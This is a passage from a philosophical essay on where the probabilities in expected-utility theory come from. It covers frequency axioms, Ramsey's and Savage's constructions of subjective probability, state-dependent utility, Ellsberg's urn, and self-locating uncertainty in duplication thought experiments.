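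Mixing two lotteries becomes shuffling two sequences. A third sequence, made of 0s and 1s, serves as instructions. At each 0 we take the next unused outcome from the first sequence, and at each 1 the next unused outcome from the second. Write C for the concert and N for nothing:

- first sequence: C, N, C, N, …
- second sequence: N, C, N, C, …
- instructions: 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, …
- result: C, N, N, C, C, N, N, C, …

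If the 0s have limiting frequency a, and an outcome has limiting frequency p in the first sequence and q in the second, its limiting frequency in the result is ap + (1−a)q, the same formula as for mixing lotteries. The formula depends on taking the next unused outcome from the chosen sequence. If we instead took the outcome at the same place in that sequence, the example would give C, C, C, C for ever, even though only half the outcomes in each original sequence are concerts.

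Hu's three axioms translate the VNM axioms:

1. The agent's ranking of sequences is complete and transitive.
2. If she prefers A to B and B to C, some shuffle of A and C is exactly as good as B.
3. A is at least as good as B exactly when A shuffled with C is at least as good as B shuffled with C. The two shuffles must draw on A and B with the same limiting frequency, which must be above 0, but their instructions may differ in every other way.

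An agent satisfies these axioms if and only if there is a utility function such that she ranks sequences by their long-run average utility. This is the limit, as T grows, of the average utility of the first T outcomes. Since each outcome x has limiting frequency p(x), the limit is the sum of p(x) × u(x), which is the VNM formula. With the earlier utilities, dinner for ever averages 0.6 and the alternating sequence averages 0.5.

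### What indifference means for sequences

Hu has to prove that the agent is indifferent between two sequences with the same frequencies because, unlike two lotteries with the same odds, they can be different objects.

In the simplest case of the proof, there is a concert every evening except evenings 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, when there is nothing. The exceptions never stop, but they become so rare that the limiting frequency of concerts is 1. We can make this sequence by shuffling "all concerts" with "all nothing", using instructions that have a 1 only on the exceptional evenings. Instructions with no 1s would give us "all concerts". Both sets of instructions select from "all concerts" with limiting frequency 1, so by the third axiom the two results compare as "all concerts" compares with itself, and the agent must be indifferent between them. Hu extends this to sequences with more outcomes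 by splitting off one outcome at a time.

Someone might still reject this indifference, and therefore one of the axioms. It requires ranking a million evenings of nothing followed by endless concerts equal to concerts from the first evening. No mortal or impatient person would accept that ranking if the sequence were a calendar of her future. Von Neumann and Morgenstern avoided this difficulty by setting aside preferences between different periods, and suggested placing all the events at a single moment, preferably in the immediate future.

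So it is better to read a sequence as a record of how a gamble would turn out if someone repeated it, with the agent receiving only one of the entries. Hu's version for finite sequences practically requires this reading, because it needs a fourth axiom, that a sequence is exactly as good as any number of repetitions of itself. This would make one concert as good as a thousand if the agent received every entry, but it just makes 1 in 2 equivalent to 500 in 1,000 if the entries only record the odds.

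However, this reading removes much of the appeal of a long-run average. Someone who will take a gamble thousands of times has good reason to care about the average, because it is roughly what she will get per gamble. An agent who receives only one entry gets either the concert or nothing. Hu's theorem shows that the frequency reading fits the VNM axioms exactly, but it gives this agent no new reason to rank a single gamble by its average.

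### Whether both sides must accept the odds

Publicly known odds also matter for a popular defence of independence, which is that people who violate it can lose money and get nothing in return. An agent with preferences like those Allais described might prefer a 33% chance of $2,500 to a 34% chance of $2,400, but prefer $2,400 for certain to a 33-in-34 chance of $2,500.

Someone draws one of 100 tickets and first announces only whether it is among tickets 1 to 34. The other 66 pay nothing. A switch controls the prizes on the 34. On "safe" they all pay $2,400, and on "risky" 33 of them pay $2,500 and one pays nothing. The switch starts on "safe". Before the announcement, the agent pays a cent to move it to "risky", because she prefers a 33% chance of $2,500 to a 34% chance of $2,400. If she then hears that the ticket is among the 34, she pays another cent to move the switch back, because "safe"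 now guarantees her $2,400. She has spent two cents to leave the switch where it started. If the ticket is one of the other 66, she has spent a cent on a change that didn't affect her prize.

One objection is that this looks foolish only if she accepts the stated odds. She might believe that moving the switch makes a ticket among the 34 more likely, in which case she thinks her first cent bought something. Or she might change her mind between the two payments because she learns something that makes the losing ticket seem more likely than 1 in 34. In either case, she and the person taking her money disagree about the facts, and her preferences may be consistent.

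Traders make a similar distinction. In true arbitrage, a trader buys something in one market while selling it for more in another, and profits whatever happens. "Statistical arbitrage" makes money only if the trader's probabilities are right. The hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management relied on trades of this kind and collapsed in 1998.

The objection is mostly right, though the agent's loss does not depend on the odds. As long as the switch has no effect on the draw, she ends up one or two cents poorer on every ticket than if she had left it alone. But we need agreed odds to describe what she was choosing between. Without them, we cannot say that her two preferences violate independence, so we cannot blame the loss on that violation.

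A "Dutch book" is a set of bets that an agent accepts one at a time and that together lose money whatever happens. Dutch book arguments don't require anyone to give her the odds in advance, but they cannot replace the argument for independence. *There are no coherence theorems*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that they constrain only an agent's degrees of belief, not her preferences.

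If VNM probabilities belong to the agent's environment, one agreed source of chance is arguably enough to apply the theorem outside casinos. For example, every lottery could be built from tosses of a coin that people have already tossed many thousands of times. The agent's preferences among these lotteries determine her utilities for all the outcomes, including outcomes that normally have nothing to do with coins. We could then measure how likely she thinks other events are by comparing bets on them with bets on the coin.

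This is a good reply, much as one accurate ruler is enough to measure a whole house. But it assumes that the agent can be given a probability and then use it to choose. Some systems turn observations directly into actions without separately estimating probabilities, and it is unclear how anyone could offer such a system a lottery with a chosen p. Using a coin also doesn't explain why an agent would use probabilities at all.

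### A single day on the mountain

A farmer who sows every year can sensibly use the frequency of bad summers. The mountaineer deciding whether to try for the summit today has a harder problem, because she has to choose which days to count. Suppose storms came on 20% of past July days, on 50% of July days with falling air pressure, and on 30% of July days with falling pressure and a west wind. Today is a July day with falling pressure and a west wind, so it belongs to all three groups. She might prefer the most specific group, but if she keeps adding details, the group will eventually contain only today. The frequency of storms in that group is 0 or 1, and she can't know which until the evening. Philosophers call this the reference class problem.

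Hu suggests that the frequency approach could be extended to subjective probability, understood as a person's estimate of the long-run frequency in a random sequence she faces. The mountaineer could then use her judgement about the number, but she would still need to say which sequence's frequency she was estimating.

Chance is a more promising interpretation for single events. A chance is the tendency of a physical set-up to produce a certain result, and the set-up can have that tendency even if it runs only once. If someone tosses a coin once and then melts it down, the coin can still have had a 50% chance of landing heads. Perhaps the atmosphere above the mountain also gives today's storm a definite chance, though nobody knows the exact figure.

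But chances change over time. Once the coin has landed under a cup, the chance that it shows heads is either 0 or 1, yet someone who hasn't looked should surely bet as she would have before the toss. Her 50% now describes her ignorance, and it is 50% because that was the earlier chance. Von Neumann and Morgenstern thought of their events as future ones, "so as to make all logically possible alternatives equally admissible", so they did not have to deal with uncertainty about events that had already happened.

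### The chance of being the original

Al wakes up in a similar position, because no future event could decide whether he is the original. Could his probability of one half come from an earlier chance?

A different version of Al's story does involve such a chance. The researchers toss a fair coin during the night. On heads they leave Al asleep in his bed, and on tails they destroy him and replace him with a duplicate. Either way, only one man wakes up, and the chance that he would be the original was 50%. If the researchers repeated the procedure with many volunteers, about half of the men who woke up would be originals. If the envelope contains a ticket only when the man is the original, it is a lottery in the same sense as a bet on a coin toss.

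In Elga's story, the original and the duplicate each had a chance of 1 of waking up. The researchers didn't toss a coin, and no other physical process selected one of the two men to be Al. Von Neumann and Morgenstern assumed that the people in their theory were "completely informed about the physical characteristics of the situation", so that only chance events and other people's decisions remained uncertain. Al has all the relevant physical information but is still uncertain which of the two men he is.

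Adding a coin to Elga's story does not by itself determine how confident Al should be that he is the original. Suppose a fair coin decides which man sleeps in Room 1 and which in Room 2. Before looking at his door, Al is 90% confident that he is the original, and he thinks this has nothing to do with the coin. If he then finds a 1 on the door, he should remain 90% confident that he is the original, and so be 90% confident that the coin put the original in Room 1, even though the chance of that was 50%. To get a probability of one half from the coin, he must assume that finding himself in Room 1 is no evidence about how it landed. This assumption is about belief and does not follow from the physics of the coin.

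The frequency of originals depends on what the researchers count. If they repeat Elga's procedure every night and make a list with one entry for each man who wakes up, half of the entries will be originals. If they instead interview every original twice and every duplicate once, and list each interview, two-thirds of the entries will be originals. People disagree about a similar choice in Sleeping Beauty, a puzzle about someone who wakes once or twice depending on a coin toss. Counting each man once is a natural choice, but anyone who justifies it by saying that the men are alike in the relevant ways is already using the equal-credence principle.

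The average over the list also need not match anyone's own results. A long-run average is attractive to a gambler because his results will come close to it. If he bets on a fair coin every night, he will win about half the time. But suppose the researchers duplicate the same original every night, and everyone who wakes up chooses the envelope. The original gets a ticket every time, and each duplicate wakes up in the experiment once and gets nothing, so nobody wins half the time even though half of the men on the list get tickets.

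Their memories make the problem worse, because the new duplicate shares the original's apparent memories. After a hundred nights, both men wake up remembering a hundred envelopes with a ticket in each. If they went by that record, each would expect another ticket, and one of them would be wrong. The researchers' list would instead lead each to put the probability at one half. Both frequencies are accurate, so Al needs a further reason to use the second. Elga's rule would give him one, but the p in his mixture would then depend on a principle about what he should believe, and not only on a frequency or chance.

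## Probabilities derived from indifference between bets

The mountaineer could not find the right list of days to count, and Al got his one half from a rule about what he should believe. Perhaps we can get probabilities from how people bet instead, without frequencies or such rules. An agent who doesn't mind whether her ticket wins on heads or on tails probably finds the two equally likely. Several theorists turn this inference into a definition and calculate p from the agent's indifference.

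The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti proposed the simplest version. Pawitan and Lee (2021), in *On rereading Savage*, compare it to two children sharing a cake, where one cuts and the other chooses. Suppose the mountaineer must name a price for a contract that pays $100 if a storm comes today. A guide then decides whether she buys or sells the contract at that price. If her credence in a storm is 25%, naming $10 might force her to sell for too little, and naming $40 might force her to pay too much. She should therefore name $25, from which we can infer her credence.

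This works only if every extra dollar is worth the same to her, which is roughly true of small sums but false of large ones. Von Neumann and Morgenstern took p as given and measured utility, whereas de Finetti took the utility of money as given and measured p, so combining the two methods would be circular.

### Ramsey's coin

In his 1926 essay "Truth and Probability", the Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey found a way to start with neither. Pawitan and Lee group Ramsey with de Finetti, but his essay had a more ambitious aim. *A simpler and more realistic subjective decision theory* (Gaifman and Liu, 2017) describes that aim as recovering a person's degrees of belief and utilities together from her decisions.

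Ramsey begins with a proposition that the agent does not care about in itself, which he called "ethically neutral". For most people, "this coin will land heads" is a good example. We offer her two bets:

- the concert if the coin lands heads, nothing if it lands tails
- nothing if the coin lands heads, the concert if it lands tails

If she prefers the concert to nothing and yet is indifferent between the bets, Ramsey defines the probability of heads as 1/2. To see why, write h for that probability. If she maximises expected utility, her indifference means that

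h × u(concert) + (1−h) × u(nothing) = h × u(nothing) + (1−h) × u(concert),

which simplifies to (2h − 1) × (u(concert) − u(nothing)) = 0. The utilities differ, so h must be 1/2. If the prizes had been equally good, she would have been indifferent whatever she thought of the coin.

The calculation assumes that the probabilities of heads and tails sum to one, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Frank Ramsey* point out. An agent who gave each side a weight of 0.4 would also be indifferent to the swap. Her indifference shows only that the weights are equal, and we get 1/2 by stipulating that the weights of a proposition and its negation sum to one.

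We can now use the coin to measure utilities. A prize has utility 0.5 if she ranks it equal to a coin toss between the concert and nothing, and 0.75 if she ranks it equal to a toss between the concert and a prize with utility 0.5. If there are enough prizes to fill the gaps, we can repeat this to find dinner's utility of 0.6 as precisely as we like, using no probability other than one half.

That solves the problem we had with the urn. When the agent was indifferent between dinner and a concert if the ball was red, we learned only that u(dinner) = P(red). Now we know from the coin that u(dinner) is 0.6, so P(red) is 0.6 as well. More generally, suppose she ranks some prize B equal to a bet that gives A if q is true and C if it is false. Then

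P(q) = (u(B) − u(C)) / (u(A) − u(C)).

Ramsey's definition works only if the coin is neutral, meaning that a prize is worth the same to the agent whether the coin lands heads or tails. A superstitious agent might value a prize twice as much if she wins it on heads. If winning nothing is worth zero to her and h is her credence in heads, she is indifferent between winning the prize on heads and winning it on tails when 2h = 1 − h. Her credence in heads is then 1/3, but by Ramsey's definition it would be 1/2. To rule this out, we would have to know that she ranks "the concert, and heads" equal to "the concert, and tails", but nobody can offer her that choice without interfering with the toss.

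Ramsey's defenders can say that one coin whose outcome the person doesn't care about is enough, and that most people don't care how a coin lands. I doubt many would dispute that in practice, but it would be better not to need the assumption. Elliott's *Ramsey without Ethical Neutrality* proves a representation theorem in Ramsey's tradition without that assumption.

### Savage's acts and states

Savage's 1954 book, *The Foundations of Statistics*, starts with a set of states instead of a special coin. Each state describes the world fully enough to determine the consequence of every available act. An act is a function that assigns a consequence to each state. For the mountaineer, climbing leads to the summit if the weather holds and to a frightening retreat if a storm comes, while staying in the hut leads to a quiet day in either state.

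The states can concern past events as well as future ones. Pawitan and Lee stress that the theory applies unchanged to a bet on a horse race that has already finished, as long as the bettor does not know the result. It therefore also applies to the coin that has already landed under a cup.

Savage assumes that the agent's ranking of acts is complete and transitive, and that it obeys the sure-thing principle. Pawitan and Lee illustrate the principle with four bets on three horses:

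| Bet | Horse A wins | Horse B wins | Horse C wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| On A | $100 | $0 | $0 |
| On B | $0 | $100 | $0 |
| On A or C | $100 | $0 | $100 |
| On B or C | $0 | $100 | $100 |

If she prefers the bet on A to the bet on B, she must prefer the bet on "A or C" to the bet on "B or C". Within each pair, both bets pay the same if C wins, so horse C gives her no reason to choose one over the other.

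Savage's own example was a businessman who would buy a property if he knew that the Republicans would win the next election, and would also buy it if he knew that the Democrats would. He should therefore buy it without waiting for the result. Pawitan and Lee object that the businessman compares only two acts, whereas the formal principle relates four. *Decision Making under Uncertainty*, a set of MIT lecture notes, explains that the principle implies the businessman's reasoning. But the principle also requires more than that, so someone could accept his reasoning and still be unsure about the example with the horses.

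Event A counts as at least as likely as event B for the agent if she ranks a prize on A at least as high as the same prize on B. This definition works only if her ranking doesn't depend on the prize. If she would rather win a concert on rain than on a red card, she must also prefer to win a dinner on rain. Savage made this a postulate. He also required that a better consequence remain better whichever event it depends on, unless the agent treats that event as impossible. Finally, she must prefer some consequence to another, because her bets would reveal nothing about her beliefs if she were indifferent between all consequences.

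We then have a ranking of events, but not yet numerical probabilities. With finitely many states, a ranking can satisfy all of these conditions even though no probability function agrees with it. Savage gets numerical probabilities by dividing the set of states more and more finely.

Suppose someone tosses a coin six times, and the agent doesn't care which of the 64 possible sequences would win her a ticket. She would rather win the ticket if it rains than if any of 19 given sequences comes up, but with 20 sequences she prefers to bet on the coin. Her probability of rain is therefore between 19/64 and 20/64, or about 0.297 and 0.313. With ten tosses there are 1,024 sequences, and if her preference switches between 307 and 308 of them, the probability is between about 0.2998 and 0.3008. More tosses narrow the range toward a single number. Nobody has told her that the coin is fair. We know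 she treats the sequences as equally likely because she is indifferent between bets on them.

Savage's postulate for this purpose is rather strong. If an agent prefers one act to another, she must be able to divide the states into finitely many pieces, each so small that changing either act's consequence on that piece alone to any other consequence would not reverse her preference. This requires infinitely many states. It also rules out consequences so bad that any chance of them, however small, would reverse a preference, much as the VNM continuity axiom does.

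It seems odd that rationality should require the world to be infinitely divisible. A defender can answer that the agent only has to be able to imagine a coin that someone keeps tossing. A better answer is that Savage's postulate is stronger than he needed. *Savage for dummies and experts* (Abdellaoui and Wakker, 2020) replaces it with two conditions. The first is that there can't be infinitely many separate events that the agent finds equally likely and does not treat as impossible. The second applies when the agent prefers one act to another, but improving the worse act throughout some event would reverse that preference. Improving it on some part of that event must then make the agent indifferent between the two. The resulting theorem covers some cases with finitely many states, such as bets on a die whose faces are equally likely. The second condition requires a part of exactly the right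 size to produce indifference, instead of the pieces too small to affect a preference that Savage's postulate requires.

Once the agent has a probability for every event, each act gives her a lottery over consequences. Savage's postulates imply that she is indifferent between acts that give her the same lottery, which the VNM framework assumes. They also imply that her ranking of lotteries satisfies the VNM axioms, so Savage could use the VNM theorem to obtain her utilities. The p in the theorem is still an input, but it now comes from Savage's construction.

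### Anscombe and Aumann's wheel

In 1963 Frank Anscombe and Robert Aumann published a much shorter derivation. They assume that the agent can bet on a roulette wheel with known chances as well as on events such as rain. Suppose we offer her a choice between a concert ticket if it rains and the same ticket if the wheel stops on a sector covering 30% of the rim. If she is indifferent between the two bets, her probability of rain is 0.3.

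This gives us one number at a time. Why should the numbers behave as probabilities? Suppose that a ticket if it stays dry is worth the same to her as a chance d on the wheel. We let the wheel choose, with equal chances, whether she holds the rain ticket or the dry ticket. Whatever the weather does, she then has a 50% chance of the concert. By substitution, that must be as good as an equal mixture of a 30% chance and a chance d:

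0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × d = 0.5, and therefore d = 0.7.

The probabilities of rain and no rain sum to one because the agent obeys independence and does not care whether the wheel spins before or after the weather is known. The second condition is harmless for rain, but the economist Jacques Drèze objected to it where the agent can influence events. Suppose the wheel gives an archer either a bet that he will hit the target or a bet that he will miss, with equal probability. If it spins before he shoots, he will do whichever wins his bet. If it spins afterwards, he has only an even chance of winning.

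The wheel's 30% is still an assumption, and the method is only as good as our interpretation of that number. *Decision Making under Uncertainty* notes that the method gives little insight into how to think about subjective beliefs, and that many decision problems contain nothing like a roulette wheel. *A Subjective Spin on Roulette Wheels* (2003) instead defines mixtures of acts from the agent's preferences alone. These mixtures obey the same algebra as mixtures made with a wheel, so one can state the same axioms without assuming objective chances.

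Defenders of the original method can also say that it was never meant to explain where all probabilities come from. Someone who already trusts that the wheel has a 30% chance of winning learns that her probability of rain is also 30% when she finds that she is indifferent between betting on the wheel and betting on rain for the same prize.

She must be indifferent between the bets, though, rather than unable to rank them. If she prefers neither bet when the wheel offers 20%, and still prefers neither when it offers 40%, we have only found a range for her credence. Savage and de Finetti face the same problem, because they also assume she can compare every pair of bets.

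### A prize that cannot exist in every state

Savage defines an agent's preferences between consequences by her preferences between constant acts, which give the same consequence in every state. An agent prefers concerts to dinners if she prefers the act that always gives a concert to the act that always gives dinner. Savage's proof requires a constant act for every consequence.

Gaifman and Liu show how strange constant acts can be. A traveller chooses between flying to a nearby city and taking the train. If the flight leaves as usual, one consequence of choosing it is arriving by plane at a certain time. A constant act with that consequence would have the traveller arrive by plane at that time even in the state where the airline has cancelled the flight. Similarly, if we treat a wet outdoor concert and a dry one as different consequences, the agent would have to rank an act that gives her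 a dry outdoor concert in the rain.

We can sometimes imagine impossible things well enough to compare them, and that might satisfy Savage's defenders. Gaifman and Liu object that a theory of someone's actual beliefs should not depend on her views about physical impossibilities. They prove that two constant acts are enough, provided that she prefers one to the other and that every act has only finitely many possible consequences. Every consequence that some act could really produce then gets a utility. Roughly, if a ticket voucher and an empty envelope are available whatever the weather, we can compare a dry concert with gambles between those two in the dry states, so we never need to imagine a dry concert in the rain.

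I find this convincing. Real decisions involve only finitely many consequences, and it's easy to think of two prizes that anyone could hand over in any weather.

### Mr Smith's bets

A prize that can exist in every state may still be worth more in some states than in others. In 1971 Aumann wrote to Savage about a man whose wife needs an operation that will either cure her or kill her. Drèze published the letter in a 1987 collection as *Letter from Robert Aumann to Leonard Savage, 8 January 1971*. *Do bets reveal beliefs* (Baccelli 2015) develops the case. The man, Mr Smith, is a surgeon, so his wife would like to know how likely he thinks she is to survive. She could try to find out from his bets.

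Suppose his credence in success is one half, and each dollar is worth 1 unit of utility to him if she lives. The probability inferred from his bets then depends on how much a dollar would be worth to him if she died.

He might become more cautious if the operation fails, so that x dollars would then be worth only √x to him. Suppose he can bet either that the operation fails or that it succeeds and an unrelated event also happens, which has a joint probability of 10%. With $100 at stake, the bet on failure is worth 0.5 × 10 = 5 and the other is worth 0.1 × 100 = 10, so he seems to think failure is less likely. With $9 at stake, the values are 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 and 0.1 × 9 = 0.9, so he seems to think failure is more likely. This breaks Savage's postulate that the size of the prize must not affect which event he prefers to bet on, so we would at least notice that something was wrong.

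He might instead be so devastated that no sum of money would mean anything to him. He would then pay nothing for a bet on failure. His preferences satisfy all of Savage's postulates, but the construction gives failure a probability of zero, though he believes it is one half.

Or he might enjoy everything half as much if his wife died. Each dollar would then be worth 0.5 to him, so he would be indifferent between getting $100 on success and $200 on failure. He again satisfies every postulate. But if we assume that money is worth the same to him in both cases, we wrongly conclude that he gives success a probability of 2/3, and his wife would be using that number to make a decision about her life.

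The arithmetic behind this is very simple. An expected utility adds up products of probability and utility, and we can change both factors without changing a product:

| | First state | Second state |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Utility of a prize | u | u |
| New probability | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| New utility of the same prize | 2u | ⅔u |
| Product, before and after | 0.5u | 0.5u |

Every act keeps the same score, so we can't infer the agent's probabilities from any choice between acts. The same construction works for any p strictly between 0 and 1, not just 0.25. We give the first state probability p and multiply its utilities by 0.5/p, then give the second state probability 1−p and multiply its utilities by 0.5/(1−p).

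In the first pair of rows, a prize has the same utility in both states, but whether that makes this pair the natural one depends on which prizes we hold constant. The statisticians Mark Schervish and Joseph Kadane and the philosopher Teddy Seidenfeld illustrated this in 1990 with an example about currencies. In a simplified version, a dollar will buy 300 yen in the first state and 100 yen in the second. An agent thinks the states equally likely and values a dollar equally in both. An analyst who pays her in dollars finds probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5. Another analyst pays her in yen and assumes that a yen has constant value. Since a yen is worth three times as many dollars in the second state, the agent will give up three times as much for a yen there, and this analyst finds probabilities of 0.25 and 0.75. Both analysts can represent all her choices, so neither will ever find a false prediction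 by the other.

So Savage's theorem yields a unique probability only if we assume that utility does not depend on the state, which his postulates do not imply. *A Theory of Bayesian Decision Making* concludes that we cannot test whether Savage's probabilities represent someone's beliefs, even if a probability function does describe those beliefs. According to Baccelli, Ramsey's method does not avoid this problem. If Ramsey's prizes can occur whether or not a proposition is true, their value may depend on whether it is true, and if they cannot, we have no way even to describe the problem. The number that Al attaches to being the original also mixes belief and value.

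Savage replied to Aumann that the consequences should be described more fully. Mr Smith either wins $50 and has a living wife or wins $50 and is a widower, and he may value these as differently as he likes. This is sensible, but the construction then requires impossible constant acts, such as one that gives him $50 and a living wife even when the operation kills her. Thinner descriptions avoid this problem but let the value of a consequence vary with the state. Gaifman and Liu use only two constant acts, which reduces the problem of impossible acts, but those two prizes must still be worth the same in every state for the probabilities to be the agent's beliefs.

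Another reply is that the ambiguity is harmless. We need only the products to predict what someone will choose, and setting utility equal across states is a convention, like choosing a unit of length. Ramsey moved some way towards this view in a 1929 postscript, *Probability and Partial Belief*, where he replaced the psychological reading of his probabilities with one that treats them as a consistency condition on the theory that we act to maximise expected utility. That may satisfy an economist who studies insurance, but it won't satisfy Mrs Smith, because she asked what her husband believes.

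Edi Karni and David Schmeidler tried to answer her question by asking Mr Smith to rank imaginary lotteries as well as his actual bets. The lotteries are over combinations such as "$100, and the operation has succeeded", with the odds stated. Mr Smith is told to suppose that success and failure each have a probability of one half, whatever he really thinks. Under that supposition, he is indifferent between an extra $100 on success and an extra $200 on failure, so a dollar after failure is worth half as much to him as a dollar after success. He is also indifferent between those stakes in his actual bets, so his real credence in success must be one half too.

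The method works for Mr Smith when he is cautious or downhearted, and *On the determination of subjective probability by choices* argues that the method's probabilities are right even where Anscombe and Aumann's method gives a different answer. But the stated odds are probabilities we have given him, as von Neumann and Morgenstern did. Some of the imaginary lotteries also differ in how likely his wife is to survive, which he never gets to choose. Baccelli accepts this and concludes that any complete solution must use preferences that go beyond choices. I think that is right if the aim is to discover beliefs. But it gives up much of what made bets attractive, because if we may ask Mr Smith to rank impossible options, we could also just ask him how he thinks the operation will go.

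### Ellsberg's urn

In the objections so far, the agent has a probability but we may be unable to find it. In 1961 Daniel Ellsberg described choices that are inconsistent with any probabilities. In his example, an urn contains 30 red balls and 60 balls that are black or green in an unknown proportion. Someone draws one ball.

Most people would rather win $100 if the ball drawn is red than if it is black, because they know that 30 balls are red, but the number of black balls could be anything from 0 to 60. Most people would also rather win $100 if the ball is black or green than if it is red or green, because they know that 60 balls are black or green, but the number that are red or green could be anything from 30 to 90.

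If these people have a probability for each colour and prefer the likelier bet, the first choice gives P(red) > P(black). The second gives P(black) + P(green) > P(red) + P(green), and so P(black) > P(red), which contradicts the first. Changing the utility of money doesn't remove the contradiction, because the only prizes are $100 and nothing. The choices also violate the sure-thing principle, since the two bets in each pair pay the same on green. In the table of horses, this is like preferring a bet on A to a bet on B, but a bet on "B or C" to a bet on "A or C".

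Savage's defenders mostly answer that the usual choices are mistakes. Savage treated the postulates as norms, much like rules of logic, and he changed his own answers to Allais's problem when he noticed that they violated the postulates. In 1961 Howard Raiffa argued against the usual choices in Ellsberg's problem. Suppose a fair coin decides which of the two choices counts. Someone with the usual preferences wins on red if the coin lands heads and on "black or green" if it lands tails. If the ball is red, she wins on heads, and if it is black or green, she wins on tails, so she has a 50% chance whatever the colour. If she reverses both choices, she wins on black if the coin lands heads and on "red or green" if it lands tails, which again gives her a 50% chance whatever the colour. She strictly preferred both parts of the first plan, yet the two plans offer the same chances.

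This is a strong argument, but it uses the substitution that the critic of independence already doubts. Someone who dislikes unknown odds can say that the coin removes them in both plans, but that they remain when there is no coin. She might, for instance, judge each bet by the lowest chance of winning that the urn allows. Red then scores 1/3 and black 0, while "black or green" scores 2/3 and "red or green" 1/3. The usual preferences therefore follow from a clear rule.

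*Is It Always Rational to Satisfy Savage's Axioms?* (Gilboa, Postlewaite and Schmeidler, 2009) argues that where we lack information, any choice of probabilities is arbitrary, and it is more rational to admit this than to pretend otherwise. Ellsberg's urn is perhaps not the best case for this argument. Most people would be indifferent between a bet on black and a bet on green, and since black and green balls together make up 60 of the 90, it would be natural to give each color a probability of 1/3. The argument is more persuasive about something like a war or a new technology, where no symmetry suggests a number. A defender of Savage can still reply that the agent has to act, and that an arbitrary probability at least keeps her choices consistent with each other, though consistency is a poor reason to think that she had the probability all along.

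### Beliefs without expected utility

Savage's construction assigns probabilities to a person only if their preferences obey the sure-thing principle. This seems too strict, because people with Allais's preferences know that the 100 tickets are equally likely. They just don't rank gambles by expected utility.

Machina and Schmeidler (1992), in *A More Robust Definition of Subjective Probability*, aim to separate beliefs from attitudes to risk without relying on independence. They drop the sure-thing principle and strengthen Savage's condition on likelihood comparisons. Suppose red and black are mutually exclusive events, and an agent would rather have the better of two unequal prizes on red and the worse one on black than the other way round. She must then prefer to have the better prize on red for every pair of unequal prizes, whatever she would get on the remaining events, as long as both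 bets give the same thing there. This condition applies only when two prizes trade places, while the sure-thing principle covers every kind of change, including the one in Allais's problem, where an option with two possible prizes competes with a sure one.

Together with Savage's other postulates, this gives the agent a unique probability for each event. She ranks acts by the lotteries they produce, and she always prefers a higher chance of a better prize. Machina and Schmeidler call such an agent "probabilistically sophisticated". The agent who ranked lotteries by (c + d)/(1 + d), where c was the chance of the concert and d the chance of dinner, could be probabilistically sophisticated. She violates substitution, but we can still infer from her bets how likely she thinks rain is.

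An agent's preferences can therefore supply the probabilities that the VNM theorem assumes without committing her to the independence axiom. She could accept that her acts are lotteries and still reject the theorem's conclusion about how to rank them.

The weaker condition does not help with Mr Smith, because Machina and Schmeidler keep Savage's assumption that better prizes remain better in every state, and their own condition again requires that the choice of prizes makes no difference. It also rules out Ellsberg's choices. Most people prefer $100 on red to $100 on black when green pays nothing, but prefer to have the other $100 on black when green also pays $100. Both choices are between putting a $100 prize on red and putting it on black, and the preference reverses when only the prize on green changes. So someone with these preferences has no probability for black on this definition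 either.

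## Uncertainty about one's location treated as ordinary uncertainty

In Savage's framework, a full description of the day's weather determines the outcome of each of the mountaineer's acts. Even a complete description of the night doesn't do this for Al, because two men wake up, only one has a ticket in his envelope, and the description doesn't determine which of them Al is. The obvious fix is to use centred worlds as the states, so that each state also specifies which man he is.

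The philosopher David Lewis made this repair in *Attitudes De Dicto and De Se* (1979) and concluded that "very little" of decision theory would have to change.

### Lost in the library

Lewis borrows an example from the philosopher John Perry. Rudolf Lingens has lost his memory and is wandering around the Stanford library. He reads a biography of Rudolf Lingens and a detailed account of the library. With each book he can rule out more ways the world might be, but he can't learn from any number of books that he is the man in the biography.

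In Lewis's own example, two gods know every fact about their world. One lives on the tallest mountain and throws down manna, the other lives on the coldest mountain and throws down thunderbolts, and neither knows which he is. If they found out, they would know more, even though they already knew every fact about their world. Lewis concludes that to believe something is to ascribe a property to oneself. For example, someone who believes that a certain glue dissolves in acetone ascribes to himself the property of living in a world where it does. Ordinary belief about the world is then a special case of belief about one's own position.

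This matters for choice. Suppose Lingens has worked out that he is either on the sixth floor at Stanford, where the way out is down, or on a low floor of Harvard's Widener Library, where the way out is up. He has also read that an amnesiac is lost in each building. The table shows what happens to him in each kind of world.

| | He is the Stanford man | He is the Harvard man |
|---|---|---|
| Both men go down | gets out | stays lost |
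| Stanford man down, Harvard man up | gets out | gets out |
| Stanford man up, Harvard man down | stays lost | stays lost |
| Both men go up | stays lost | gets out |

The first row is a single world that is good for Lingens if he is one man and bad if he is the other, so no utility for the world as a whole can guide him. We have to attach utilities to centred worlds instead:

EU(act) = the sum of P(w, c) × u(consequence of the act for the person marked c in world w), over all centred worlds (w, c).

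If Lingens is 70% confident that he is at Stanford, and getting out is worth 1 and staying lost is worth 0, then going down has an expected utility of 0.7 and going up has 0.3. The other man's choice doesn't change these values, as long as Lingens doesn't care about the other man and treats their choices as independent.

We can split P(w, c) into P(w) × P(c | w). The first factor is Lingens's credence that w is the actual world, which could come from a roulette wheel or from Savage's construction. The second is a location weight, his credence that he is at c given that w is the actual world. The case for treating both factors alike is good. The weights sum to one, he would revise them on seeing a sign that reads "Widener" just as he would revise any credence on new evidence, and without them he has no way to choose a staircase.

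### Dr Evil's duplicate

The formula doesn't specify the location weights. For people who can't tell their situations apart, Elga sets the weights using the equal-credence principle, which he defends with a thought experiment about a villain.

Dr Evil is in a base on the moon, about to destroy the Earth, when the Philosophy Defense Force sends him a message saying that it has made a duplicate of him, in a replica of the base, who is reading the same message. The Force will torture the duplicate unless the duplicate surrenders within ten minutes. Dr Evil knows that the Force never lies. Suppose that torture would lower his utility by 100 and giving up his plan would lower it by 10. If q is his credence that he is the duplicate, his expected loss is 100q if he refuses and 10(1−q) if he surrenders, so he should surrender if q is above 1/11. Under Elga's principle q is 1/2, so he should surrender.

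Dr Evil can't use his memories of a whole life as Dr Evil to settle who he is, because the duplicate has them too. Elga compares him with O'Leary, who is locked in the trunk of his car overnight. O'Leary wakes at 1:00 and again at 2:00, by which time he has forgotten the first waking. On both occasions he remembers no earlier waking, so he can't tell from memory whether it is 1:00 or 2:00.

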